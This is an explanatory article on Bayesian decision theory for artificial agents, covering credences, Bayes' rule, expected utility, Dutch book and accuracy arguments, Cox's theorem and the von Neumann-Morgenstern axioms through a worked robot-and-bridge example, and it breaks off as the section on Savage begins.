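# Rational inference and decision-making for artificial agents: Bayesian theory and what it leaves out

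## What do probability and expected utility ask of an agent?

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to form beliefs and choose actions under uncertainty. It joins two older ideas. Bayesian probability represents beliefs as numbers and gives a rule for updating them on new evidence. The English clergyman Thomas Bayes set out its core in an essay published in 1763. Expected utility theory ranks actions by the average value of their possible results, and goes back to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the combination in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1954. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and AI developers all use it, and many AI developers treat it as the standard model of a rational machine.

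The theory is about agents, broadly defined. The course notes *Intelligent Agents* (Tinelli and Russell, 2018) define an agent as any system that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors such as wheels or arms. People and delivery robots both qualify. The notes call an agent rational if it tries to maximise some measure of performance. Rationality depends on expected success given what the agent has perceived, so a rational act can still turn out badly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of a pedestrian who starts across a street just as a door comes loose from an airliner overhead. Crossing was still rational, because it would nearly always have succeeded and the pedestrian could not have foreseen the door.

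For example, a robot has to decide whether to cross a bridge. One in a hundred bridges of this type is faulty. Each has an alarm, which goes off on 90% of faulty bridges and 5% of sound ones. Crossing a sound bridge is worth +10 to the robot, crossing a faulty one is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The robot's credence that the bridge is faulty starts at 0.01. This credence is a prior because the robot holds it before it has any evidence from the alarm. The 90% and 5% figures are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The two likelihoods need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same evidence under rival hypotheses.

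Put together, these numbers spread the robot's belief over four possibilities.

| Possibility | Credence before the alarm | Credence after the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm sounds | 0.0090 | 0.154 |
| Faulty, alarm silent | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm sounds | 0.0495 | 0.846 |
| Sound, alarm silent | 0.9405 | 0 |

Each column obeys the laws of probability. No credence is negative, the credences over the whole list sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. Credences that obey these laws are coherent. (Why anyone's beliefs should obey them is a separate matter, which Bayesians usually argue from betting losses or from accuracy.)

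Conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule for learning, turns the middle column into the last one. After learning evidence E, the agent's new credence in a hypothesis H is its old credence in H given E. The tutorial in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into simple steps. The agent first sets to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, here the two silent ones. It then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Those credences were 0.0090 and 0.0495, and rescaling preserves their ratio of 2 to 11. The alarm is equally certain in both remaining possibilities, so it gives the robot no reason to change how much it favours one over the other.

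Bayes' rule is the same operation as a formula:

$$Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(E \mid H)\,Cr(H)}{Cr(E)}$$

For the bridge, this is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by the total probability of an alarm, 0.0585, which gives about 15.4%. People often expect a much higher figure from an alarm that catches nine faults in ten. Among 10,000 such bridges, 100 would be faulty, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 without faults, 495 would also set it off, so only 90 of the 585 alarms would come from faulty bridges.

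### Utilities and the choice

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$. The rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Before the alarm, crossing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and waiting has 0, so the robot should cross. After the alarm, crossing has an expected utility of 0.846 × 10 − 0.154 × 100, or about −6.9, so the robot should wait even though the bridge is probably fine. With these stakes, waiting is better whenever the probability of a fault is above one in eleven, or about 9%, and the alarm has raised it to 15.4%.

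Utilities need not measure money or self-interest. Most decision theorists now treat them as a measure of preference, and someone has to supply them for a robot. The robot needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If crossing a faulty bridge were worth −10 instead of −100, the ranking would be unchanged (safe crossing, then waiting, then the fall), but crossing after the alarm would have an expected utility of about +6.9, and the robot should go. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example in which two sets of utilities rank a walker's outcomes identically, but the walker should take an umbrella under one set and leave it at home under the other. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on their zero point or unit, so doubling every utility in the bridge problem and adding 7 would not change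 what the robot should do.

An agent can meet all these requirements and still have unreasonable beliefs or values. A second robot that began with a credence of one in a billion that the bridge was faulty would pass every test so far. So would one that gave falling into the river a utility of +1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Binmore (2017) says in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's axioms require an agent's decisions to be consistent with one another, but do not require its probabilities to be accurate.

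### What the robot takes for granted

Even this minimal theory rests on assumptions about the agent, and the bridge example made four of them without comment.

Bayesian theory assumes that the agent's list of possibilities is complete, so the true environment is on it. This assumption is called realizability. But the robot's list had only four entries, and none of them covered an alarm wired to the next bridge or a bridge that is sound but icy. Conditionalisation can never raise the credence of a possibility that is missing from the list. A designer can add those two and then think of more, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out a more basic problem. An agent that lives inside its world is smaller than that world, so it cannot store even one fully accurate model of it, let alone every model that might be true. Savage knew about the problem and confined his theory to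 what he called "small worlds", where an agent can work through every piece of information it might ever receive before any of it arrives. Binmore reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Science is not a small world, and in Binmore's example, nobody blames Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

The theory also assumes that the robot knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This follows from the laws of probability, because a logical truth holds in every possibility on the list and so must have credence 1. Suppose the robot has the bridge's drawings and load tables in memory, is certain of them, and could deduce from them, after a week of arithmetic, that this bridge will fail. Then its credence of 0.01 was incoherent even before any alarm. Real machines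 cannot avoid this kind of incoherence. Some deductions take longer than the machine has, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every sentence of standard first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth.

The theory leaves out the work of calculation. The bridge problem takes a few multiplications, but the work can grow very fast. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts make more than a billion possibilities, and three hundred make more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Savage conceded that planning a picnic or playing chess on his principle was "utterly beyond our power", in a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). The work can matter in small problems too. A robot that ignores the alarm and always crosses averages 8.9 per bridge, while one that heeds it averages about 9.3. If listening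 and updating use time and battery worth more than that difference of 0.4, the robot does better to ignore the alarm. Working out whether to ignore it also takes time and battery.

Finally, the bridge problem treats the robot as standing outside the system it models. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in mind and never has to think about the brain doing the playing. They contrast him with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change. Every physical machine is in Emmy's position. The robot's processor is as much a part of the world as the bridge is, so a complete model of the world would have to contain the robot and the model itself. Other machines nearby may also predict what the robot will do. In the bridge problem, $P_A$ was easy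 to fill in because the choice to cross carries no information about whether the bridge is faulty. When an agent's choice is evidence about the world, decision theorists disagree about what $P_A$ should mean.

These assumptions overlap a good deal. The agent is smaller than the world because it is part of the world, and its limited size is a large part of why its list is incomplete and its deductions are unfinished.

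### A standard, a design, a description

How much damage the idealisations do depends on what the theory is for, and people put it to quite different uses.

One use of the theory is as a standard of rational belief and choice, which an agent can fall short of. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that this normative use covers two activities, since an agent can use the standard to guide its own actions and an outsider can use it to judge somebody else's. Some Bayesians defend the idealisations by distinguishing how things ought to be from what an agent ought to do. On this view, the robot's credences ought to fit its drawings, but it does not follow that the robot ought to stand at the bridge for a week doing arithmetic. This reply seems fair, but it leaves the robot without advice on what to do in the next ten seconds.

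The theory can also serve as a design for a machine. In the first chapter of his textbook *Probability theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduces an imaginary robot and treats the laws of probability as its rules of reasoning. Russell and Norvig, in their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, use rationality to develop principles for building successful agents. In Bayesian statistics, scientists use real software of this kind. They state some hypotheses and feed in the data, and a program simulates an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The idealisation is useful here because scientists would gain little from a program that copied human limitations.

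A machine can make the choices that maximize expected utility without calculating it. A robot with no credences, only a wire from the alarm to the brakes, crosses when the alarm is silent and stops when it sounds. It earns the same average of about 9.3 as a robot that calculates expected utility. If the share of faulty bridges falls to 0.5%, however, the probability of a fault after an alarm is only about 8.3%, which is below the tipping point. Once the calculating robot has the new figure, it will cross despite the alarm, while the wired robot will keep stopping until somebody rewires it.

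The theory can also be used to describe behaviour. An observer assumes that an agent roughly maximises expected utility, then uses its actions to infer its beliefs and desires or to predict its next move. The bridge example shows how imprecise such inferences can be. Someone who saw the wired robot at work, knew the payoffs and the alarm's error rates, and assumed that the robot maximised expected utility could conclude only that its prior for a fault lay between about 0.55% and 49%. Any prior in that range would produce the same behaviour, and this robot has no prior at all.

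The theory often fails to predict what people do. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, they tended to gamble. A theory that predicts these choices has to treat the two descriptions as different outcomes, but a standard of rationality that did so would count as rational what looks like a plain mistake.

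Bermúdez concludes from conflicts like this one that no single version of decision theory can fill all three roles of guiding, assessing and explaining action. Buchak finds this mostly convincing. Bermúdez also argues that the roles depend on one another so closely that no version can fill even one of them. Buchak disagrees, because the people who assess an agent can draw on facts that the agent itself cannot use. An engineer, for example, can fault the robot for working with a list of only four possibilities, but the robot cannot reach the same criticism because it has only that list to reason with.

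## Why should degrees of belief obey the laws of probability?

Probability began as a way to divide the stakes in games. In one problem that Pascal and Fermat discussed in 1654, two players each stake 32 coins on being the first to win three rounds, but have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. If they played another round, the leader would either win all 64 coins or be level and entitled to 32. Pascal therefore awarded the leader 48, three quarters of the pot. Counting cases gives the same share, because the next two rounds could go in four equally possible ways and the leader would win the game in three of them. Shares calculated by counting automatically obey the laws of probability. Here, for example, the two players' shares must add up to one because each case goes to exactly one player.

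In his 1763 essay, Bayes reasoned in the opposite direction, from the results of trials to the unknown chance that produced them. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed this into a general method of inference over the following decades. A rival view treated a probability as a frequency in a long run of repeated events. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, trace this view to Antoine Augustin Cournot and John Venn. When Andrei Kolmogorov published the modern axioms in the 1930s, he also justified them with frequencies. If an event happens m times in n trials, m/n must lie between 0 and 1.

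A degree of belief is not a count of anything, though. Consider a forecaster who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will stay dry. Tomorrow happens only once, so no tally of days will ever contradict either number. What is wrong with the pair? Ramsey in 1926 and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937 answered that a clever bookmaker could take money from such a forecaster whatever the weather. The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to derive the laws of probability from consistency with logic, and Jaynes built the reasoning of his imaginary robot on Cox's result. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences which break the laws are needlessly inaccurate. (Ramsey and Savage also derived credences from an agent's preferences, an argument that belongs with the case for expected utility.)

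### Losing money in any weather

Suppose the forecaster treats each credence as a fair price, and so will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells the forecaster both tickets, they cost 1.20 and exactly one of them pays, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.40, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.80 and collect 1.

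De Finetti's theorem covers any finite list of events. For each event, the agent names one price at which it must be willing to either buy or sell a bet on the event. Some set of bets at these prices guarantees the agent a loss if and only if no probability distribution fits the prices.

Both halves have short proofs. The guaranteed loss is easiest to see as geometry. Plot the forecaster's credences as the point (0.6, 0.6). The truth will turn out to be either (1, 0) for rain or (0, 1) for no rain, and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between these two, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1). More events mean more dimensions and more corners, one corner for each way that the events could turn out together. A set of credences is coherent exactly when it lies in the convex hull of the corners, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Predd, Osherson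 and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit this test to de Finetti. A flat wall can always separate a point outside such a shape from the shape itself, and the direction perpendicular to the wall gives the bookmaker a list of stakes $b_i$. If $p_i$ are the agent's credences and $v_i$ are the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), then at every corner

$$\sum_i b_i\,p_i > \sum_i b_i\,v_i$$

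The left side is what the agent pays for the tickets, and the right side is what they return. For (0.6, 0.6), the direction is (1, 1), meaning one ticket of each kind, so the agent pays 1.20 and gets back 1.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's prices match a probability distribution, no finite collection of bets at those prices can lose in every possible case. Each bet has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, so any finite collection of them does too, whereas a collection that lost in every case would have a negative average.

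The damage can also be measured. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake. For the forecaster, this profit is 0.10. The running time grows polynomially with the number of events and corners, but thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion corners.

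Critics accept the theorem but have questioned almost every step from it to the conclusion that incoherence is irrational. One objection is that the forecaster can refuse to bet. Another is that incoherence can also guarantee a profit. If a foolish bookmaker bought both tickets from the forecaster at 0.60 each, the forecaster would gain 0.20 for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this into a mock "Czech book" argument for being incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Hájek also answered it by proposing that an agent should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A forecaster with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 0.60 and make the same profit.

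Using money for the payoffs also causes a problem, because bets that are acceptable one at a time need not be acceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus, and who might take either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Measuring the payoffs in utility handles this example, but it requires a good part of the theory of rational choice.

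Ramsey was probably more concerned with inconsistency than with losing money. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". The forecaster's two tickets are together worth exactly 1 whatever the weather, yet the forecaster values them at 1.20. This reading looks more convincing because an agent who avoids bookmakers can still be inconsistent. It still assumes that credences determine the values of bets and that each bet has a single value. A cautious trader who would buy either ticket at 0.40 but sell only at 0.60 has no single price, and nobody can make a book against them.

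The argument also needs somebody to know where the corners are. Take a person who is unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem because they have not heard that anyone has proved it. The theorem is true at every corner, so any credence below 1 exposes them to a guaranteed loss. A credence of one half may still be the sensible response to what they know, and the bookmaker who exploits it needs to know some difficult mathematics, not just the person's prices. (The theory of logical inductors keeps the idea of exploitation but considers only traders who can compute their bets efficiently.)

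### Consistency with logic

Cox did without bets. He supposed that an agent gives each claim A, in the light of information U, a plausibility $(A \mid U)$, which is a real number on some scale. He then made two main demands. The plausibility of not-A must depend only on the plausibility of A. And the plausibility of A-and-B must depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is given, so that some function F combines them:

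$$(A \wedge B \mid U) = F\big((B \mid A \wedge U),\ (A \mid U)\big)$$

In ordinary probability, F is multiplication. Cox set out to show that it has to be, apart from a change of scale.

His main step uses three claims. An agent can work out the plausibility of A-and-B-and-C by joining A to B first or by joining B to C first. Logic treats these as the same claim, so the two calculations must agree. If z is the plausibility of A, y that of B given A, and x that of C given both, agreement means that

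$$F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)$$

This is the associativity equation. If F is smooth enough, every solution becomes ordinary multiplication once the scale is relabelled. Similar reasoning about negation leads to a relabelling on which the plausibilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Cox concluded that any agent who meets his demands is using probabilities, though perhaps on a different scale.

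Because Cox's argument leaves us free to relabel plausibilities, the forecaster that reports 0.6 and 0.6 can still satisfy his requirements. Suppose every number it reports is a coherent probability raised to the power of about 0.74. A report of 0.6 then stands for a probability of one half, and the reports combine exactly as Cox requires. His argument constrains how plausibilities fit together, but something else, such as a rule for betting, is needed to fix the scale.

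Cox's result also depends on smoothness. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade constructed an agent that gives A-and-B the smaller of the two plausibilities in Cox's rule. On a finite set of possibilities, such an agent can satisfy both of Cox's main demands, but no relabelling turns its plausibilities into probabilities. Cox's further assumptions exclude this agent because taking the smaller number is not a smooth enough operation.

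Smoothness alone does not rescue the theorem, however. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, builds a world of just twelve possibilities, in four groups of three, and gives each one a weight. The agent's plausibilities are ordinary proportions of weight, with one exception. When the information U leaves the whole of the last group open, a tiny amount δ of weight moves from one member of that group to another. A perfectly smooth F fits all the resulting numbers, and the rule for negation is the usual 1 − x. But the two routes through the fractions 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 now disagree:

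$$F\big(\tfrac{3}{5}, F(\tfrac{5}{11}, \tfrac{11}{19})\big) = \tfrac{3-\delta}{19} \qquad F\big(F(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{5}{11}), \tfrac{11}{19}\big) = \tfrac{3}{19}$$

So F is not associative, and no rescaling can turn these plausibilities into probabilities. The three-claims argument fails here because it applies only to values x, y and z that occur as successive steps through one nest of events. All three fractions occur in Halpern's world, but never in the same nest. A finite world has finitely many nests, so logic leaves F unconstrained almost everywhere.

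Cox had partly seen the problem. In a follow-up paper, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern concedes that Cox explicitly assumed in 1946 that the associativity equation holds for all values. That assumption makes the theorem correct at that point, but it turns associativity into a premise, and the argument was attractive because associativity seemed to follow from logic. People have offered several ways to close the gap.

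| Repair | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Density, by Jeff Paris (1994) | Nests of events come as close as desired to every triple of values | The agent needs infinitely many propositions |
| Equations everywhere, close to Cox's own | The functional equations hold even for values that no belief takes | There is little reason to demand this |
| Extra coins | The agent also has beliefs about endless tosses of a fair coin | It must have opinions on matters that it never cared about |
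| One scale for all problems | The same rules apply in every problem, and the problems together supply all the values | The argument no longer applies to one finite problem alone |
| Repetition, by Terenin and Draper | The rules must still work if the agent imagines the same experiment happening again | It also needs a continuity assumption |

Paris's condition fails even for a pair of dice, the case Terenin and Draper designed their version to cover. Using a single scale for all problems seems closest to what Cox and Jaynes intended, since they wanted one method of reasoning for everything.

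In practice the counterexample is mild. Halpern's plausibilities differ from probabilities by at most δ, which can be arbitrarily small, and he conjectures that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to a probability in some sense. The requirement that belief be a single real number is harder to accept. It means an agent can always rank any two claims or call them equally plausible, even if one is about a horse race and the other about the origin of life. Halpern also points out that all the versions of Cox's theorem he knows of exclude beliefs with finitely many gradations. This is awkward for a digital machine, which might store each plausibility in eight bits and so have 256 levels of belief.

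### Closer to the truth

The third justification starts from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, where 1 is the ideal credence in a true claim and 0 the ideal in a false one. The Brier score, introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, adds up the squared distances from the ideal, so lower scores are better. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the forecaster scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 if it rains, and the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so the forecaster could have been more accurate without knowing anything about the weather.

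Joyce proved in 1998 that, on any measure of inaccuracy that satisfies his axioms, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Predd and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of scoring rules, every incoherent set has a coherent rival with a strictly better score in every possible case, and no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every case. In one of their examples, one event implies the other, as heavy rain implies rain. Credences of 0.95 in heavy rain and 0.55 in rain are incoherent, and credences of 0.6 and 0.9 score better in all three possible situations.

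The picture of corners and convex hulls explains this result too. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as squared distance from the corner that turns out to be true. Moving a point outside the hull to the nearest point of the hull, here from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to every corner at once. The direction of the move also gives the relative stakes of the bets in the Dutch book. For other scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. Conversely, no rival can do at least as well as coherent credences in every case, because coherent credences give themselves a better expected score than they give any rival.

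That last step requires the scoring rule to be strictly proper, meaning that an agent always expects its own credence to score best. The Brier score has this property. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were plain distance instead of squared distance, the agent would expect 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The argument would also fail with plain distance, because the penalties for any pair of credences in rain and no rain would sum to 2 across the two kinds of weather. No pair could then score better than another in both, so the argument would not count against the forecaster. The argument therefore needs a reason to require strictly proper rules, and Joyce gave one in 2009. With any other rule, an agent with certain coherent credences would expect some alternative to score at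 least as well, even though there is evidence to which those credences are the only rational response. This reasoning comes close to assuming that coherent credences are rational, and Hájek has criticised it. Continuity is less of a worry, since Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces it with the weakest condition that suffices.

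Other objections concern what follows from a better score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses an agent who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and whose credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that beats these on the Brier score whichever way the coin lands has a credence in heads other than 0.7, so the agent can get the guaranteed improvement only by departing from the evidence. The example is a little strained, because anyone who knows the chance of heads can work out the chance of tails. But it shows that accuracy in every possible case and fit with the evidence are different goals.

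The comparison also assumes that the agent's list of propositions stays fixed. A forecaster with a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion about "no rain" scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster always beats one with a credence of 0.5 in both propositions, who scores 0.50. Averaging the scores instead of adding them does not solve the problem, because an agent who is certain of one logical truth and has no other opinions then gets a perfect score.

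Finally, the credences must not influence the facts. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If the agent has the incoherent credences 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind-reader makes X true. Otherwise, the mind-reader acts to make the agent's credences inaccurate. The incoherent agent gets an inaccuracy score of 0.05, while the lowest score any coherent agent can get is 0.50. An agent whose beliefs other machines can read may face a similar situation, and then the theorem does not give it a reason to be coherent.

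### Changing credences over time

All of these arguments concern an agent's credences at a single moment. An agent could be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday but have very different credences on each day, despite learning nothing in between. Conditionalisation therefore needs a separate argument. David Lewis devised one, which Paul Teller first published in 1973.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* gives a numerical example. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that the barometer will fall tonight and 0.1 that it will fall and rain will follow tomorrow. Its credence in rain given a fall is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, but it plans to adopt a credence of only 0.4 in rain if it sees the barometer fall. This morning, a bookmaker who knows of the plan sells the agent three tickets at prices the agent considers fair. The first costs 0.10 and pays 1 if the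 barometer falls and it rains. The second costs 0.40 and pays 0.50 if the barometer does not fall. The third costs 0.02 and pays 0.10 if the barometer falls. The agent has now spent 0.52.

If the barometer falls, the bookmaker returns tonight and buys a ticket from the agent for 0.40, which the agent by then thinks is a fair price. The ticket pays 1 if it rains.

| What happens | The agent's tickets pay | Tonight's sale brings in | Agent pays out for rain | Total received |
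|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 0.50 | none | none | 0.50 |
| Fall, then rain | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fall, no rain | 0.10 | 0.40 | none | 0.50 |

The agent loses 0.02 every time. If it planned to move to a credence above 0.5, the bookmaker would reverse all the trades. Brian Skyrms proved conversely in 1987 that nobody can construct such a scheme against a coherent agent that conditionalises.

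This argument makes all the assumptions of the ordinary Dutch book argument, plus one about learning. The bookmaker has to prepare the bets in advance, so both sides must know that the agent will learn only whether the barometer falls. An agent that also discovers that the barometer is broken may have good reason to stop at 0.4. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019; abstract on PhilArchive) stresses that the theorems need "non-trivial assumptions about which evidence you might acquire". The usual assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, a list of claims of which exactly one is true.

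The Monty Hall puzzle shows that conditionalising can give the wrong credence when the possible pieces of evidence do not form a partition. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it, say door 3. Conditionalising on "the prize is not behind door 3" gives door 1 a credence of 1/2. But the host might instead have revealed that the prize was not behind door 2, and both claims can be true at once, so they do not form a partition. "The host opened door 3" and "the host opened door 2" do form one, and conditionalising on what the host did leaves door 1 at 1/3, which is correct if the host chooses at random when both doors are available. Miriam Schoenfield proved more generally in 2016 that when the evidence might not form a partition, or might not be true, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalise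 on having received the evidence.

Accuracy also supports conditionalisation in the ordinary case. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that if the evidence will come from a known partition, an agent that wants the best expected score on a strictly proper rule should plan to conditionalise. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later proved, without using expectations, that if an agent's plan departs from conditionalisation, some other pairing of prior and plan has a better combined score in every possible case. Both results, like Lewis's argument, support planning in advance to conditionalise. They don't show that an agent which never had a plan must conditionalise when the evidence arrives, which takes a further argument. Both results also assume that the agent becomes certain of what it learns, an assumption Richard Jeffrey dropped in his rule for uncertain evidence.

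### Any coherent prior passes

None of these arguments determines an agent's starting credences. By de Finetti's theorem, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit against an agent with credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain, or against one with 0.5 in each. Both pairs also satisfy Cox's requirements, which restrict how plausibilities combine but not their starting values. Accuracy does not settle the choice either, because neither pair scores better in every case. If it rains, the confident pair has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0002, and if it stays dry its score is about 1.96, while the even pair scores 0.50 in both cases. The theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees that, for any two coherent sets of credences, neither beats the other in every case. Conditionalisation then starts from whatever prior the agent has, so the robot from the bridge example that began with a one-in-a-billion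 credence in a fault could update perfectly after every alarm and still walk onto a bad bridge.

An extra principle can narrow the choice. Pettigrew proved in 2016 that an agent which wants the best possible worst-case score must start with equal credence in every possibility. In the weather example, the even pair never scores worse than 0.50, while every other coherent pair scores worse than that in one kind of weather. But this attitude to risk is extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet that returns £1,000,000 if the number of stars is odd and £1 otherwise. An agent that always protects its worst case would take a certain £2 instead.

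## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

An agent with a coherent prior still needs a rule for choosing what to do, and protecting the worst case is only one candidate. Early writers on gambling used a simpler rule, to take the option with the highest average payoff in money. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which this rule works badly. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible length of game adds one ducat to the average payoff (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, and so on), so the average is infinite, and a player who followed the rule would pay any amount to play once.

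Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738, in the journal of the academy at St Petersburg, which gave the game its name. He argued that a ducat matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and proposed that the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm. The average utility of the game is then finite:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^k}\,\ln(2^k) = 2\ln 2 = \ln 4$$

The game is therefore worth 4 ducats to a player who owns nothing else, and about 11 to one who already has 1,000. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that a casino could make the prizes grow faster. If it pays 4, 16, 256 ducats and so on, squaring the prize each time, the average logarithm is infinite too. Only a utility function with an upper limit keeps the expected utility of every such game finite.

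Bernoulli also never explained why a rational person should average utilities. By the 1930s many economists doubted that utilities had magnitudes that could be averaged, because choices among outcomes that are certain reveal only how a person ranks them.

### Four axioms and a measuring scale

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both doubts in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added the proof in the 1947 edition. They started from an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and required those preferences to satisfy four axioms.

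| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries X and Y, it prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse |
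| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) |

They proved that an agent's preferences obey all four if and only if the agent always acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit. A result of this form is called a representation theorem.

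The proof builds the utility function by comparing each outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. For the robot at the bridge, the best outcome is a safe crossing and the worst is a fall, so they get utilities of 1 and 0. The robot then chooses between waiting and a gamble with probability *p* of a safe crossing and 1 − *p* of a fall. It gambles at *p* = 0.99 and waits at *p* = 0.5. Continuity ensures that the robot is indifferent at some *p* in between. For this robot that value is 10/11, which becomes the utility of waiting.

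Independence lets the robot substitute equivalents inside a larger lottery. Take an even chance of waiting or falling. The robot is indifferent between waiting and the 10/11 gamble, so it should not mind if someone swaps one for the other. After the swap, the lottery is a 5/11 chance of a safe crossing and a 6/11 chance of a fall, and 5/11 is also the lottery's expected utility. The same substitution works for any lottery *L* that gives outcomes $o_i$ with probabilities $p_i$:

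$$L \sim \Big(\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)\Big)\,\text{best} + \Big(1-\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)\Big)\,\text{worst}$$

Every lottery thus reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the robot prefers a larger chance to a smaller one. After the alarm, the chance that the bridge is sound is 0.846. This is below 10/11, so the robot waits, as before.

On this account, the utility of waiting summarises what the robot would choose and is not its reason for waiting. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The axioms are enough to justify averaging utilities, so anyone who objects to it has to reject at least one of them.

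### Probability from preference

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in bets on a roulette wheel. Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Savage described a decision in terms of states of the world, consequences, and acts, where an act is any assignment of a consequence to each state.

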